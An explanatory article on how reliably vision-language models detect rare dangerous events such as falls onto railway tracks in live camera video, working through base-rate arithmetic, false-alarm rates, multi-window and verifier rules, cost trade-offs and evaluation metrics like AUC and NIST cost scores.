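# How reliably vision-language models detect rare dangerous events in live video, and the problem of false alarms

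## From camera feed to alert

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. An operator can connect one to a security camera and tell it in ordinary words what to watch for ("report anyone who falls"), even if nobody trained it to find that event. Older camera systems mostly rely on single-purpose detectors, which engineers train to find a fixed list of things, such as guns or people on a railway track. Falls, fires, shootings and imminent accidents are rare, but a camera runs all day, so a system of either kind that judges the scene every few seconds has thousands of chances a day to raise a false alert. A stricter setting removes some of the false alerts but also some of the real ones.

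Monitoring of this sort is already widespread, though it is often hard to tell which kind of model a system uses. Hundreds of US police departments run real-time crime centers, where officers follow live data from across a city, and according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), many of these centers now use AI software such as Axon's Fusus. ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026) describes a similar plan for a county jail. In both cases, "AI" could mean either kind of model. Products that take instructions in words are already on sale. *Eluviant Debuts Aurora Flow AI Model as It Rebrands From IntelexVision* (Bosch, 2026) covers a generative model for enterprise video surveillance, and the trade notice *OpenEye web services* announces visual search and alerting with natural-language input. Neither announcement is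 evidence of how well the products work.

### One feed, step by step

This section uses the example of a camera above a station platform that should report a person falling onto the track. Hong Kong's rail operator, MTR, already runs a similar system. *Autonomous Detection and Alert with Cutting-edge Computer Vision Enhancing Platform Safety* (Tam, 2024) describes a system for 13 stations where MTR was still installing platform gates and staff had around 400 platform cameras to monitor. The system is single-purpose, and its engineers trained it on real and generated images of railway scenes. The steps below assume that a vision-language model processes the feed from one of those cameras instead.

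The software first discards most of the video frames. Surveillance footage often runs at 30 frames a second, but Google's Gemini models sample one frame a second by default, according to Google's documentation. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. Developers can choose a higher rate, which requires more computation. A fall from a platform edge lasts about a second, so only one sampled frame may show it, although the person usually stays in view on the rails for longer.

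Next the software groups the sampled frames into short stretches of video called windows, and the model makes one decision per window. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026), a test on recorded surveillance footage, used windows of one, two and three seconds, because longer windows give more context but delay the alert. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a driving study, used five-second windows of five frames each and started a new window every two seconds, so neighbouring windows overlapped. At that rate, the model would make 43,200 decisions a day on the platform camera.

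A live system also has only past frames to work with, as Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out about streaming video in general in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. Some tests on recordings also use later frames. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) judged each half-second segment using frames spread over the 300 frames around it. At 30 frames a second, that is ten seconds of video, half of it from after the moment being judged. A platform camera that worked this way would raise its alert about five seconds late.

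A language model cannot take in pixels directly. It works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so something has to convert the frames. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) sets out a typical design with three parts. A vision encoder turns the frame into a grid of numerical features, a small merger network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, and the language model processes these visual tokens along with the words of the instruction. Wu and colleagues write the general form as

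$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$$

where the encoder $E_v$ maps the $T$ frames $x$ to features and the connector $P$ converts those into $L$ tokens. The number $L$ is a budget. Gemini spends 66 tokens on a frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise, so a five-frame window costs 330 or 1,290 tokens. A smaller budget is cheaper, but heavy compression can remove brief events and small objects, and a person on the rails at the far end of a platform is a small object.

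The model receives a written instruction along with the tokens. For the platform camera, it might read, "Is a person on the track or falling onto it? Answer Yes or No." Prompts in the research are similar. In one from *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, the model must answer with the digit 1 if the clip contains an anomaly and 0 if it does not. In *CogRail*, a test on railway scenes, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told the model to act as a railway traffic safety officer and gave it three options, each with a definition. Definitions are needed to settle cases such as whether a person with one foot on the rail counts as "on the track" (in CogRail, any part of the body is enough).

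The model answers in text, and ordinary software must decide whether that answer triggers an alert. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for sorting recorded police footage. The system sends the model one frame per second of video with a question such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" and accepts Yes or No. The software files any other answer under Unclear, which triggers no alert. Under one of three wordings of the question, an open model named LLaVA returned "uncertain" for 4,720 of 5,909 frames, about 80%. On a railway, the same rule would leave staff without an alert whenever the model was unsure, while sending an alert for every unclear answer would overwhelm them.

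In the last step, staff respond to the alarm. MTR's alarms appear in the station control room and at the platform supervisor's booth and stand. Staff press the emergency train stop if the alarm is critical; otherwise, the supervisor passes the case to colleagues. Tam reported that the system had detected fallen passengers and that staff had stopped the approaching train in time, but his slides don't include a count of false alarms.

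Many designs add a verifier, a second model or a person who checks an alert before anyone else receives it. A vision-language model can also come late in the chain. In *Cascading Multi-Agent Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Systems* (Rehman, De Gasperis and Shmahell, 2026), a fast detector and a second lightweight filter handle the frames that are easy to classify, and only 10.1% of frames in the case study went on to the vision-language model. This is done largely for speed. *Cerberus* (2025) reports that one vision-language model takes nearly 20 times as long to process video as a lighter model.

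### Scores and yes-or-no answers

Vision-language models are appealing because they can look for many kinds of objects and events. Detectors in the widely used YOLO family are fast but, as Rehman and colleagues note, limited to predefined categories. If a railway wants its detector to report abandoned suitcases as well as people, engineers have to collect images of suitcases and retrain it. With a vision-language model, someone can add suitcases to the text prompt instead.

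With a vision-language model, the operator may lose the ability to adjust how readily the system issues alerts. A detector gives each thing it finds a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system issues an alert. A station where reflections keep setting off the alarm can raise that threshold. Vision-language models often have no such setting. *WasteBench* (2026), a test on finding waste in images, could measure only one balance between false alarms and missed objects for each of these models, because they returned boxes around objects without scores. The detectors in the same comparison did return scores, and the researchers set their threshold at 0.25.

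How well a threshold works depends on how reliable the scores are. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) examines an intermediate kind of system, detectors that accept a text query but still return scores. With the threshold at 0.3, such a detector can discard small objects that it has located correctly, because their scores come out around 0.1. On a station platform, such an object could be a distant person on the rails. Lowering the threshold to keep small objects produces many false positives on large ones.

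The yes-or-no answer is also partly a software choice. Before a vision-language model produces an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. In Song and Lee's illustration, one input gets 0.56 for "Yes" and another gets 0.94, but both come out as "Yes". They scored the same outputs from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in two ways, once from the answer alone and once from the probabilities. On UCF-Crime, a standard collection of real surveillance videos, they allowed wrong flags on at most 1% of harmless frames. Using the probabilities raised the share of anomalous frames caught from 1.00% to 16.46%. Asking the models for a finer rating helps less, because they used only 13.5 of the 91 possible ratings on average.

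So a developer who can read the probabilities can adjust the alarm's sensitivity again. Song and Lee did not test commercial models available only through a provider's interface, which may not expose the probabilities. And 16% is still low, even considering that an event spans many frames and one hit may be enough to raise the alarm.

### Four outcomes

Each decision has one of four outcomes. A correct alert reports an event that is happening. A false alarm is an alert when the event is not happening. A missed event is a real event that triggers no alert, or triggers one too late. The fourth outcome is correct silence, when there is no event and no alert, and it accounts for nearly all of a working camera's decisions. As an invented example, suppose a railway tests its system on 1,000 recorded clips from the platform, 100 of which show a fall, and the system makes one decision per clip.

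| | Fall | No fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 correct alerts | 45 false alarms | 125 |
| No alert | 20 missed events | 855 correct silences | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real events that the system detects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Specificity is the share of harmless clips that it correctly leaves alone, the other 95%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, 80 of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all clips that contain the event, 10% in this test. Precision depends on the base rate, and falls are much rarer than this on a real platform, so the same system would have far lower precision there.

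Suppose the railway now raises the threshold, leaving 60 correct alerts and 9 false alarms. Precision rises to 87% and the false-positive rate drops to 1%, but 40 people fall without an alert instead of 20. Which setting is better depends on how bad a needless emergency stop is compared with a missed fall, which these figures don't measure.

The same trade-off appears between real models. Cavasin and colleagues labelled 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand, and 2,342 of those frames visibly showed the relevant activity. Qwen2.5-VL had a recall of 25% and a frame-level false-positive rate of 6%. The figures were 41% and 18% for LLaVA, 78% and 55% for DeepSeek-VL, and 95% and 82% for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP had the highest recall because it answered Yes to almost everything. Its precision works out at about 43%, compared with 40% for an alert on every frame. Qwen2.5-VL's precision is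 about 72%, but it missed three in four relevant frames. All four are small models from before 2026, so the figures are better evidence of how these measures behave than of what current models can do.

### Events under way and warnings before harm

A fall onto the track happens in stages. A passenger wanders near the edge, steps past the yellow line, loses balance and lies on the rails, and some time later a train comes. MTR's system has separate alarms for wandering, for crossing the yellow line and for a person on the track. The last of these goes off after the person is already on the track, but it still warns of a collision if enough time remains to stop the train. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* therefore prioritises an event's onset, such as the first loss of balance in a fall.

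Warnings are harder to mark right or wrong. When a passenger crosses the yellow line and steps back safely, an alert is correct if the railway asked for reports of people crossing the line, but a false alarm if it asked for reports of people about to fall.

Models can also confuse a present danger with a possible one. Tian and colleagues asked five open vision-language models to sort people and objects near railway tracks into three levels: safe, a potential threat that may affect trains, and a serious threat that already does. Before any railway training, the best of the five, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 48% accuracy over this and two related three-option tasks, where random guessing would score about a third. On one set of railway images it recognised 91% of the potential threats but only 12% of the serious ones, and fewer than three in ten of its "potential threat" answers were right. After training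 on railway examples, it recognised 67% of the serious threats, but its recognition of potential threats fell to 60%. Adding this step also loses part of the advantage of using a model that needs no training. The test used still images, so the models had to infer movement from position and posture. Even so, the confusion would matter on MTR's platforms, where the supervisor informs colleagues after a lesser alarm but staff stop the train after a critical one.

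## Why rare events make most alerts false

In the railway's test on recorded clips, one clip in ten showed a fall, and 64% of the alerts were real. If only one clip in 1,000 showed a fall, and the system kept the same recall (80%) and false-positive rate (5%), about 1.6% of its alerts would be real. The share drops because there would be 999 harmless clips for every fall, instead of nine, and 5% of them would still trigger false alerts.

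### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the precision at any base rate. Write $E$ for a window that contains the event, $N$ for a harmless window and $A$ for an alert. Once an alert has arrived, the probabilities of the two cases are

$$P(E \mid A) = \frac{P(E)\,P(A \mid E)}{P(A)}, \qquad P(N \mid A) = \frac{P(N)\,P(A \mid N)}{P(A)}$$

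Dividing the first by the second removes $P(A)$, the overall chance of an alert:

$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(N \mid A)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A \mid N)}$$

The left side is the odds that an alert is real. These equal the prior odds times the recall, $P(A \mid E)$, divided by the false-positive rate, $P(A \mid N)$. The prior odds, the first fraction on the right, are the number of event windows per harmless window. Precision equals the odds that an alert is real divided by one plus those odds.

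The prior odds that a recorded clip showed a dangerous event were 100 to 900. The detector's recall was 16 times its false-positive rate, so the odds that an alert was correct were 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The prior odds change with the place where the detector is used, but the factor of 16 stays the same as long as the detector performs as well on the platform as in the test.

Axelsson (2000) gives a medical example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. A positive result multiplies the odds of being ill by 99, from 1:9,999 to 1:101, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Many people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

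### One hundred cameras for a year

Suppose a rail operator has 100 platform cameras and a model that makes one decision per non-overlapping three-second window, or 28,800 decisions per camera per day. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window would produce about 29 false alarms per camera per day. Across all 100 cameras, that is 2,880 a day, or one every 30 seconds on average.

Some real detectors have performed about this badly. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) tested two conventional fall detectors on thermal video from one room of an occupied home. Both had caught nearly every fall in held-out laboratory recordings, but in the home they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day.

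Suppose also that one person a year falls onto the track in view of one of the 100 cameras, that the fall takes up one window, and that the model has 90% recall. The cameras produce about 1.05 billion windows a year, so the prior odds that a window shows a fall are 1 to 1.05 billion. An alert multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, so the odds that the alert is real are about 1 to 1.2 million. Staff would receive over a million false alarms a year and, most likely, one real alert.

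A much better model might raise only one false alarm a day across all 100 cameras, which most control rooms could tolerate. This would require a false-positive rate of about 3.5 in 10 million windows. Over a year, the model would still raise 365 false alarms against an expected 0.9 real alerts, so only about 1 alert in 400 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the model could raise only 0.9 false alarms a year, or one in 1.2 billion windows.

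The share of real alerts looks much better if the event is more common. The table gives both cases, with 90% recall throughout.

| False-positive rate per window | False alarms a day, 100 cameras | Real alerts, one event a year | Real alerts, one event a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,880 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 3,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.9 | 1 in 1,170 | 1 in 4 |
| 3.5 in 10 million | 1 | 1 in 400 | about half |
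| 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.0025 | half | nearly all |

Better recall hardly changes these figures. Raising it from 90% to 100% increases the odds that an alert is real by a ninth, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth increases them tenfold. Having more than one chance to detect each fall also helps little. A fallen person usually stays in view for longer than three seconds, which gives the model extra windows, but these can only raise the expected number of detected falls from 0.9 a year to at most 1, and the number of false alarms stays the same.

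Showing that a false-alarm rate is this low also takes a lot of footage. If false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a day, the chance of seeing none in $T$ days is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which drops to 5% when $\lambda T$ reaches about 3. A test of $T$ days without a false alarm therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below $3/T$. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) reports no false alarms from a camera-tampering detector in 9.09 hours of video, so at the same confidence level the rate could still be as high as 7.9 per camera per day.

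Junca and Junca ran a longer test of a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It reviewed 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life in the home and classified none as a fall, which puts the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 1.2 a day. That is a good result for one home, though the model detected only four of the nine staged falls visible to the camera. On 100 cameras, the same bound would allow 120 false alarms a day. The rail operator could establish a rate below one a day by running all 100 cameras for three days without a false alarm. Establishing a rate of 0.9 a year would take more than three years without one.

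### The same argument in computer security and driving

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection software, which searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. With 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, the share would be 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real even with perfect recall, and he expected that nobody would care about the alarms anymore.

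He concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is how well it suppresses false alarms, so developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not with the number of possible false alarms. In published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high to meet his requirement. The best of those that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it, though he doubted how far those results would apply to real networks.

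The rail operator has a harder problem, because Axelsson's intrusions are about 20,000 times as common per decision as its falls. A model that met his standard of 1 in 100,000 would raise 29 false alarms a day across the 100 cameras, and about 1 alert in 12,000 would be real. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching increase in intrusions. Similarly, if the operator halves the length of the windows, the model makes twice as many decisions about the same number of falls.

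Axelsson noted that the low base rate, which makes most alarms false, also means there is almost certainly no intrusion when his system raises no alarm. On the platforms, about one in 10 billion windows without an alarm would contain a fall. This isn't impressive, because a switched-off system would be wrong in only one window in a billion. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes more generally that if 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that always answers "no" is 99% accurate.

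Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba applied the same reasoning to cars three years before Axelsson, in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Engineers had built warning systems with high detection rates and low false-positive rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would come before a real collision. They added that experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already described the problem for automated detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

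All three works are older than vision-language models, but the same formula applies to any detector. A newer model avoids the problem only if its false-positive rate is low enough, and the rates of some recent video systems are far too high. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested anomaly detectors built on off-the-shelf visual features, which score each frame rather than answer questions in words. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the median was about 31,931 false alarms an hour, counted by frame. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the false-positive rate was around 89%. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is then about 1, so an alert barely changes the probability that something is wrong. When the test footage came from the same dataset as the training footage, the median was still 26,406 false alarms an hour.

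### Requiring several windows in a row

A common remedy is to wait until the model detects the event more than once. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system of single-purpose detectors that never treats a detection in one frame as an event. For example, its fire and smoke detector checks each candidate's size, colour and persistence, then requires further confirmation over several frames.

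Suppose the rail operator has a worse model than before, with a false-positive rate of 1% per window, and alerts only after three positive windows in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given harmless windows are all positive is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The rule would then reduce 28,800 false positives a day across the site to about three false alarms.

But the errors probably aren't independent. If the model mistakes a coat on the track for a person, the coat will still be there three seconds later. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate for one window, $c$ the chance that a false positive repeats in the next window, and $k$ the number of windows required. Then

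$$f_k = f \times c^{\,k-1}$$

If errors are independent, $c$ equals $f$. If each error instead has an even chance of repeating, the rate for three windows is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. The rule then cuts the rate by a factor of four, compared with 10,000 for independent errors. The site would get 7,200 positive triples a day, or about 3,600 alerts if the software merges triples from the same run. To reduce the rate to one in a million, the operator would have to require 15 positive windows in a row.

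The three-window rule also delays the alert by six seconds, because the third window ends six seconds after the first. A train at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in that time. A fifteen-window rule would delay the alert by 42 seconds.

Requiring detections in three consecutive windows also lowers recall. If the model recognises a fallen person in 90% of windows, and its misses are independent, it will recognise the person in all of the first three windows only 73% of the time. Someone who stays on the track may still trigger an alert later, but with less time left to stop the train. If the model keeps missing the person, perhaps because a pillar hides them, waiting may not help.

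How useful the rule is depends heavily on $c$, which an operator can estimate only from long stretches of its own footage. Overlapping windows tend to raise $c$ because neighbouring decisions share some frames.

### Adding a second check

The arithmetic is similar when a verifier checks each alert. An alert reaches staff only if both stages say yes, so

$$f = f_1 \times f_{2 \mid 1}, \qquad r = r_1 \times r_{2 \mid 1}$$

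Here $f_1$ and $r_1$ are the first stage's false-positive rate and recall. The verifier passes a share $f_{2 \mid 1}$ of the first stage's false alarms and a share $r_{2 \mid 1}$ of its correct alerts. Adding a verifier can't raise overall recall, because it can't recover events that the first stage missed.

If the earlier model, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, is followed by a verifier that passes 5% of false alarms and 95% of real alerts, the site's false alarms fall from 2,880 to 144 a day and recall drops to 85.5%. About 1 alert in 61,000 is then real, compared with 1 in 1.2 million before. To bring the site down to one false alarm a day, the verifier would have to reject all but one in 2,880 false alarms.

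The 5% figure has to be measured on harmless clips that the first model has wrongly flagged, because those are the only harmless clips the verifier receives in use. They show things like coats, reflections and crouching passengers. A verifier that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary platform footage may do much worse on these clips. If it wrongly flags half of them, the site gets 1,440 false alarms a day instead of 144.

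Two stages that use similar models will probably share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in vision-language models working on medical images. When a model had answered a question wrongly and then tried it again without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Medical images are very different from platform-camera footage, but the result suggests that a 50% chance of repeating an error is a reasonable guess, and perhaps too low.

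Two stages that use different evidence should share fewer errors. In Junca and Junca's home system, a simple gate first responds to movement and sound, and the vision-language model processes only the clips the gate selects. During ordinary life, the gate selected about five clips an hour, compared with the 1,200 three-second windows in an hour. Some falls may never reach the model, because a quiet, slow collapse in an already busy room does not trigger the gate. Junca and Junca did not measure how many falls the gate misses.

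### When a mostly false alarm is worth raising

Low precision may still be acceptable. If an operator can dismiss a false alarm with a glance at a screen, but a missed event would mean a death, the operator should accept many false alarms. Elkan (2001) sets out the general theory in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

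Let $p$ be the probability that the event is happening, given what the system has seen. If the system issues an alert, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, at a cost of $C_{\text{false}}$. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability $p$, at a cost of $C_{\text{miss}}$. Counting correct decisions as free, an alert is the cheaper choice on average when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

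which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If an alert has a 1% chance of being real, there are on average 99 false alarms for each real alert, so alerting is worthwhile if a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Many dangerous events easily meet this condition.

The reply also holds up fairly well in the rail example, at least for the better model. With one false alarm a day across the site, there are about 405 false alarms for each real alert. If staff need one minute to check the picture and dismiss each one, that adds up to less than seven hours of work per real alert. Almost everyone would accept that to save a life. If each alert automatically stops a train, 405 needless stops per real alert are much harder to defend. Whether this many false alarms is acceptable therefore depends on what an alert triggers and how much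 harm it can still prevent. If the train can't stop in time, a correct alert is worth far less than $C_{\text{miss}}$.

The rule applies to each alert separately, so an average precision of 1% is a slightly misleading guide. Some of the alerts behind that average may have a 20% chance of being real and others 0.01%. At a cost ratio of 99, the operator should keep the first kind and drop the second. To tell them apart, the operator needs scores that are accurate for the live camera. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. In odds form, the correction multiplies by the new prior odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose a model's probability of 0.94 for "Yes" is accurate on a test set where half the clips show a fall. On the rail operator's cameras, with one fall in about a billion windows, the same answer means the chance of a real fall is about 1 in 67 million.

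If a model answers only yes or no, changing its prompt can partly substitute for adjusting a threshold. Junca and Junca's prompt said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. When they removed that sentence, the model detected all nine visible staged falls in the home instead of four. It still raised no false alarms during ordinary life, but it began to report people who had lain down on purpose.

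### Where the cost rule fails

The larger problem is that the rule gives every false alarm the same cost, however many there are. The model with 2,880 false alarms a day would keep two people busy around the clock if each alarm took one minute to check. If the operator values that work at 50 cents an alert and a life at 10 million dollars, the work costs about 580,000 dollars per real alert. Under the rule, the system is worth running, even though only 1 alert in 1.2 million is real. But that holds only if a person who has dismissed a million false alarms examines the next alert as carefully as the first.

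Attention is limited, and a simple way to include it is to write the expected daily loss as

$$n\,c_h + \lambda_e\,C_{\text{miss}}\,\bigl[1 - r(n)\,g(n)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of false alarms a day, $c_h$ the cost of handling one, and $\lambda_e$ the number of real events a day. The term $r(n)$ is the recall of the system when its threshold allows $n$ false alarms, and $g(n)$ is the share of real alerts that staff then act on. A looser threshold raises $r$ but lowers $g$. What counts is the product of the two, and that can fall even as the model catches more events.

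This weakens the argument that high stakes justify more false alarms. In the simple rule, a large enough $C_{\text{miss}}$ justifies any number of them. Here $C_{\text{miss}}$ multiplies both the gain in recall and the loss of attention. If an extra hundred false alarms a day would make staff miss more real events than the looser threshold would newly detect, placing a higher value on each life makes that threshold worse.

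Suppose the operator's staff can properly check 200 alerts a day and pick them at random from the 2,880. They would check about 7% of the real alerts, so with 90% recall they would act on about 6% of falls. With a stricter setting that has 50% recall but produces no more than 200 alerts a day, they could check every alert and act on 50% of falls.

How quickly $g$ falls depends on how people respond to unreliable alarms, which experiments have studied. Axelsson had no such experiments from computer security, but he judged from research on power stations and factories that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person and an automated alarm together may do better than the person alone only if the alarm has a relatively low false-alarm rate. *Intrusion-Detection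 Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that a detector is useless if all its alerts are ignored, and proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and acting on none. Waiting suits a suspected hacker better than a person on the track, because staff need that time to stop the train.

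## How false alarms and missed events are counted

To choose between a strict and a loose setting, an operator needs figures for false alarms and missed events, which testers count in several ways. Suppose the rail operator tries a new model on 1,000 recorded ten-second clips, half of which show a fall. The model flags 475 of the 500 falls and 10 of the 500 harmless clips.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
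| Accuracy (share of clips judged correctly) | 96.5% |
| Recall | 95% |
| Precision in the test | 98% |
| F1 | 0.96 |
| False-positive rate per clip | 2% |
| False alarms per camera per day | 173 |
| Precision on the operator's 100 cameras | 1 in 6.6 million |

F1 combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ into one number, $2pr/(p+r)$. The system looks excellent by the first five rows but unusable by the last two, which assume that ordinary platform footage is as hard to judge as the harmless clips and that one person a year falls in view of the 100 cameras.

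Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate. If only one clip in 1,000 showed a fall, F1 would drop to 0.09, while accuracy would rise to 98%.

Converting a false-positive rate per clip into a rate per hour requires knowing how long the clips are. Here the 500 harmless clips last 83 minutes in total, so 10 false alarms (2%) amount to 7.2 an hour, or 173 a day. The same rate per clip would mean 29 false alarms a day with one-minute clips and 864 with two-second clips.

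### What the area under the curve leaves out

Research on video anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual events in footage, mostly uses a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random frame from an event gets a higher score than a random harmless frame. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

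AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no control room could use. A detector that scores 1% of harmless windows above every fall and ranks everything else correctly has an AUC of 0.99, but it can't detect any falls until the threshold is low enough to allow 288 false positives per camera per day. Another detector might score half of all falls above every harmless window but be unable to tell the other half from harmless footage. Its AUC is only 0.75, yet it can catch half the falls with no false alarms.

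AUC usually also compares frames from different cameras. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, contrast this pooled score with one that compares frames only within the same video and then averages over the videos $v$:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-), \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \Pr(s_v^+ > s_v^-)$$

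Here $s^+$ is the score of a frame from an event, $s^-$ is the score of a harmless frame, and $V$ is the set of videos that contain both kinds of frame. A detector can get a high pooled score by scoring every frame from a certain kind of camera highly. In use, it would raise a permanent false alarm on those cameras and miss events on the others.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev tested specialised anomaly detectors on UCF-Crime. Detectors with similar pooled scores differed widely on the within-video score, and some ranked differently on the two scores. On harmless footage alone, every detector gave systematically different scores to videos with different recording properties, such as resolution. The test set was also too small for pooled AUC to distinguish leading detectors by the margins papers usually report.

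In *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a detector on an extreme dataset, in which each location had either only normal videos or only abnormal ones. At new locations, its AUC was 94.55 out of 100, and it wrongly flagged 0.38% of harmless footage. They then tested it at the training locations with the two kinds of video swapped. Its AUC fell to 16.35, far below the 50 expected from guessing, and it flagged 44.10% of harmless footage, because it had mostly learned to recognise places. Real training sets are less lopsided, but the large ones collected from the web also lack normal and abnormal videos of the same scene.

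Mumcu, Jones and colleagues argue in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (2026) that researchers in video anomaly detection are working on the wrong task. A surveillance camera usually films one scene, and what is normal depends on that scene and the location within it. A fight is normal inside a boxing ring but not in the audience. Of 46 papers on the subject at major conferences in 2024 and 2025, none modelled what is normal at each location, and only five tested whether the system could locate the anomaly in the frame. Sixteen relied on a language model's built-in assumptions about what is normal.

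Their experiment compared scores on UCF-Crime with scores on StreetScene, a dataset from a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Three methods that use pretrained models without further training scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on UCF-Crime, but only 0.49 to 0.56 on StreetScene. A fourth, VERA, fell from 0.86 to 0.00. It missed every event on StreetScene because it labelled every frame normal, but the zero is partly an artefact, since the usual rule for ties would give it 0.5.

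The two datasets also contain different kinds of events, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a single scene. Methods that learned from normal video of the street itself did better, but reached only 0.67. Mumcu and colleagues accept that general models can work well for common events such as fights and falls. A person on the track is likewise dangerous at any station. Their objection applies more strongly to an instruction like "report anything unusual". It also applies to some false alarms on the railway, since maintenance workers may be on the track every night.

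### Errors per hour of video

Some evaluations run systems on hours of continuous video instead of short clips. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this with airport camera footage in TRECVID, its series of video evaluations. *TRECVid Event Detection* (Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, 2008) sets out the rules. For each event it detected, a system reported the start and end times, a confidence score and a yes-or-no decision. NIST then plotted missed events against false alarms at every confidence level.

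A worked example from NIST (2011) has one hour of video with four events. The system misses two and raises one false alarm, so its miss probability is 0.5 (one minus recall) and its false-alarm rate is one an hour. NIST combined the two into a cost score:

$$P_{\text{miss}} + \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}\,R_{\text{target}}}\,R_{\text{false}}$$

$R_{\text{false}}$ is the number of false alarms per hour, and $R_{\text{target}}$ is the expected number of real events per hour. The score is the expected penalty for all errors divided by the penalty for missing every event. A system that never raises an alarm therefore scores 1, and a score above 1 is worse than having no system.

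The score depends heavily on the assumed costs. Suppose there is one fall a year across 100 cameras, and missing it costs 10 million dollars. If a false alarm costs 50 cents of staff time, one false alarm per camera per hour adds only 0.04 to the score. If every alert stops a train at a cost of 5,000 dollars, the same rate adds 438. Like the simple cost rule, the score does not account for the limits of staff attention.

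A later NIST series, ActEV (Activities in Extended Video), mainly measures the miss probability at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it doesn't have to weight misses against false alarms. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) sets that rate at 0.1 a minute for each type of activity. For one type of event, that is 144 false alarms a day per camera, or 14,400 a day across the rail operator's site. A second measure averages the miss probability over all false-alarm rates from zero to 0.2 a minute.

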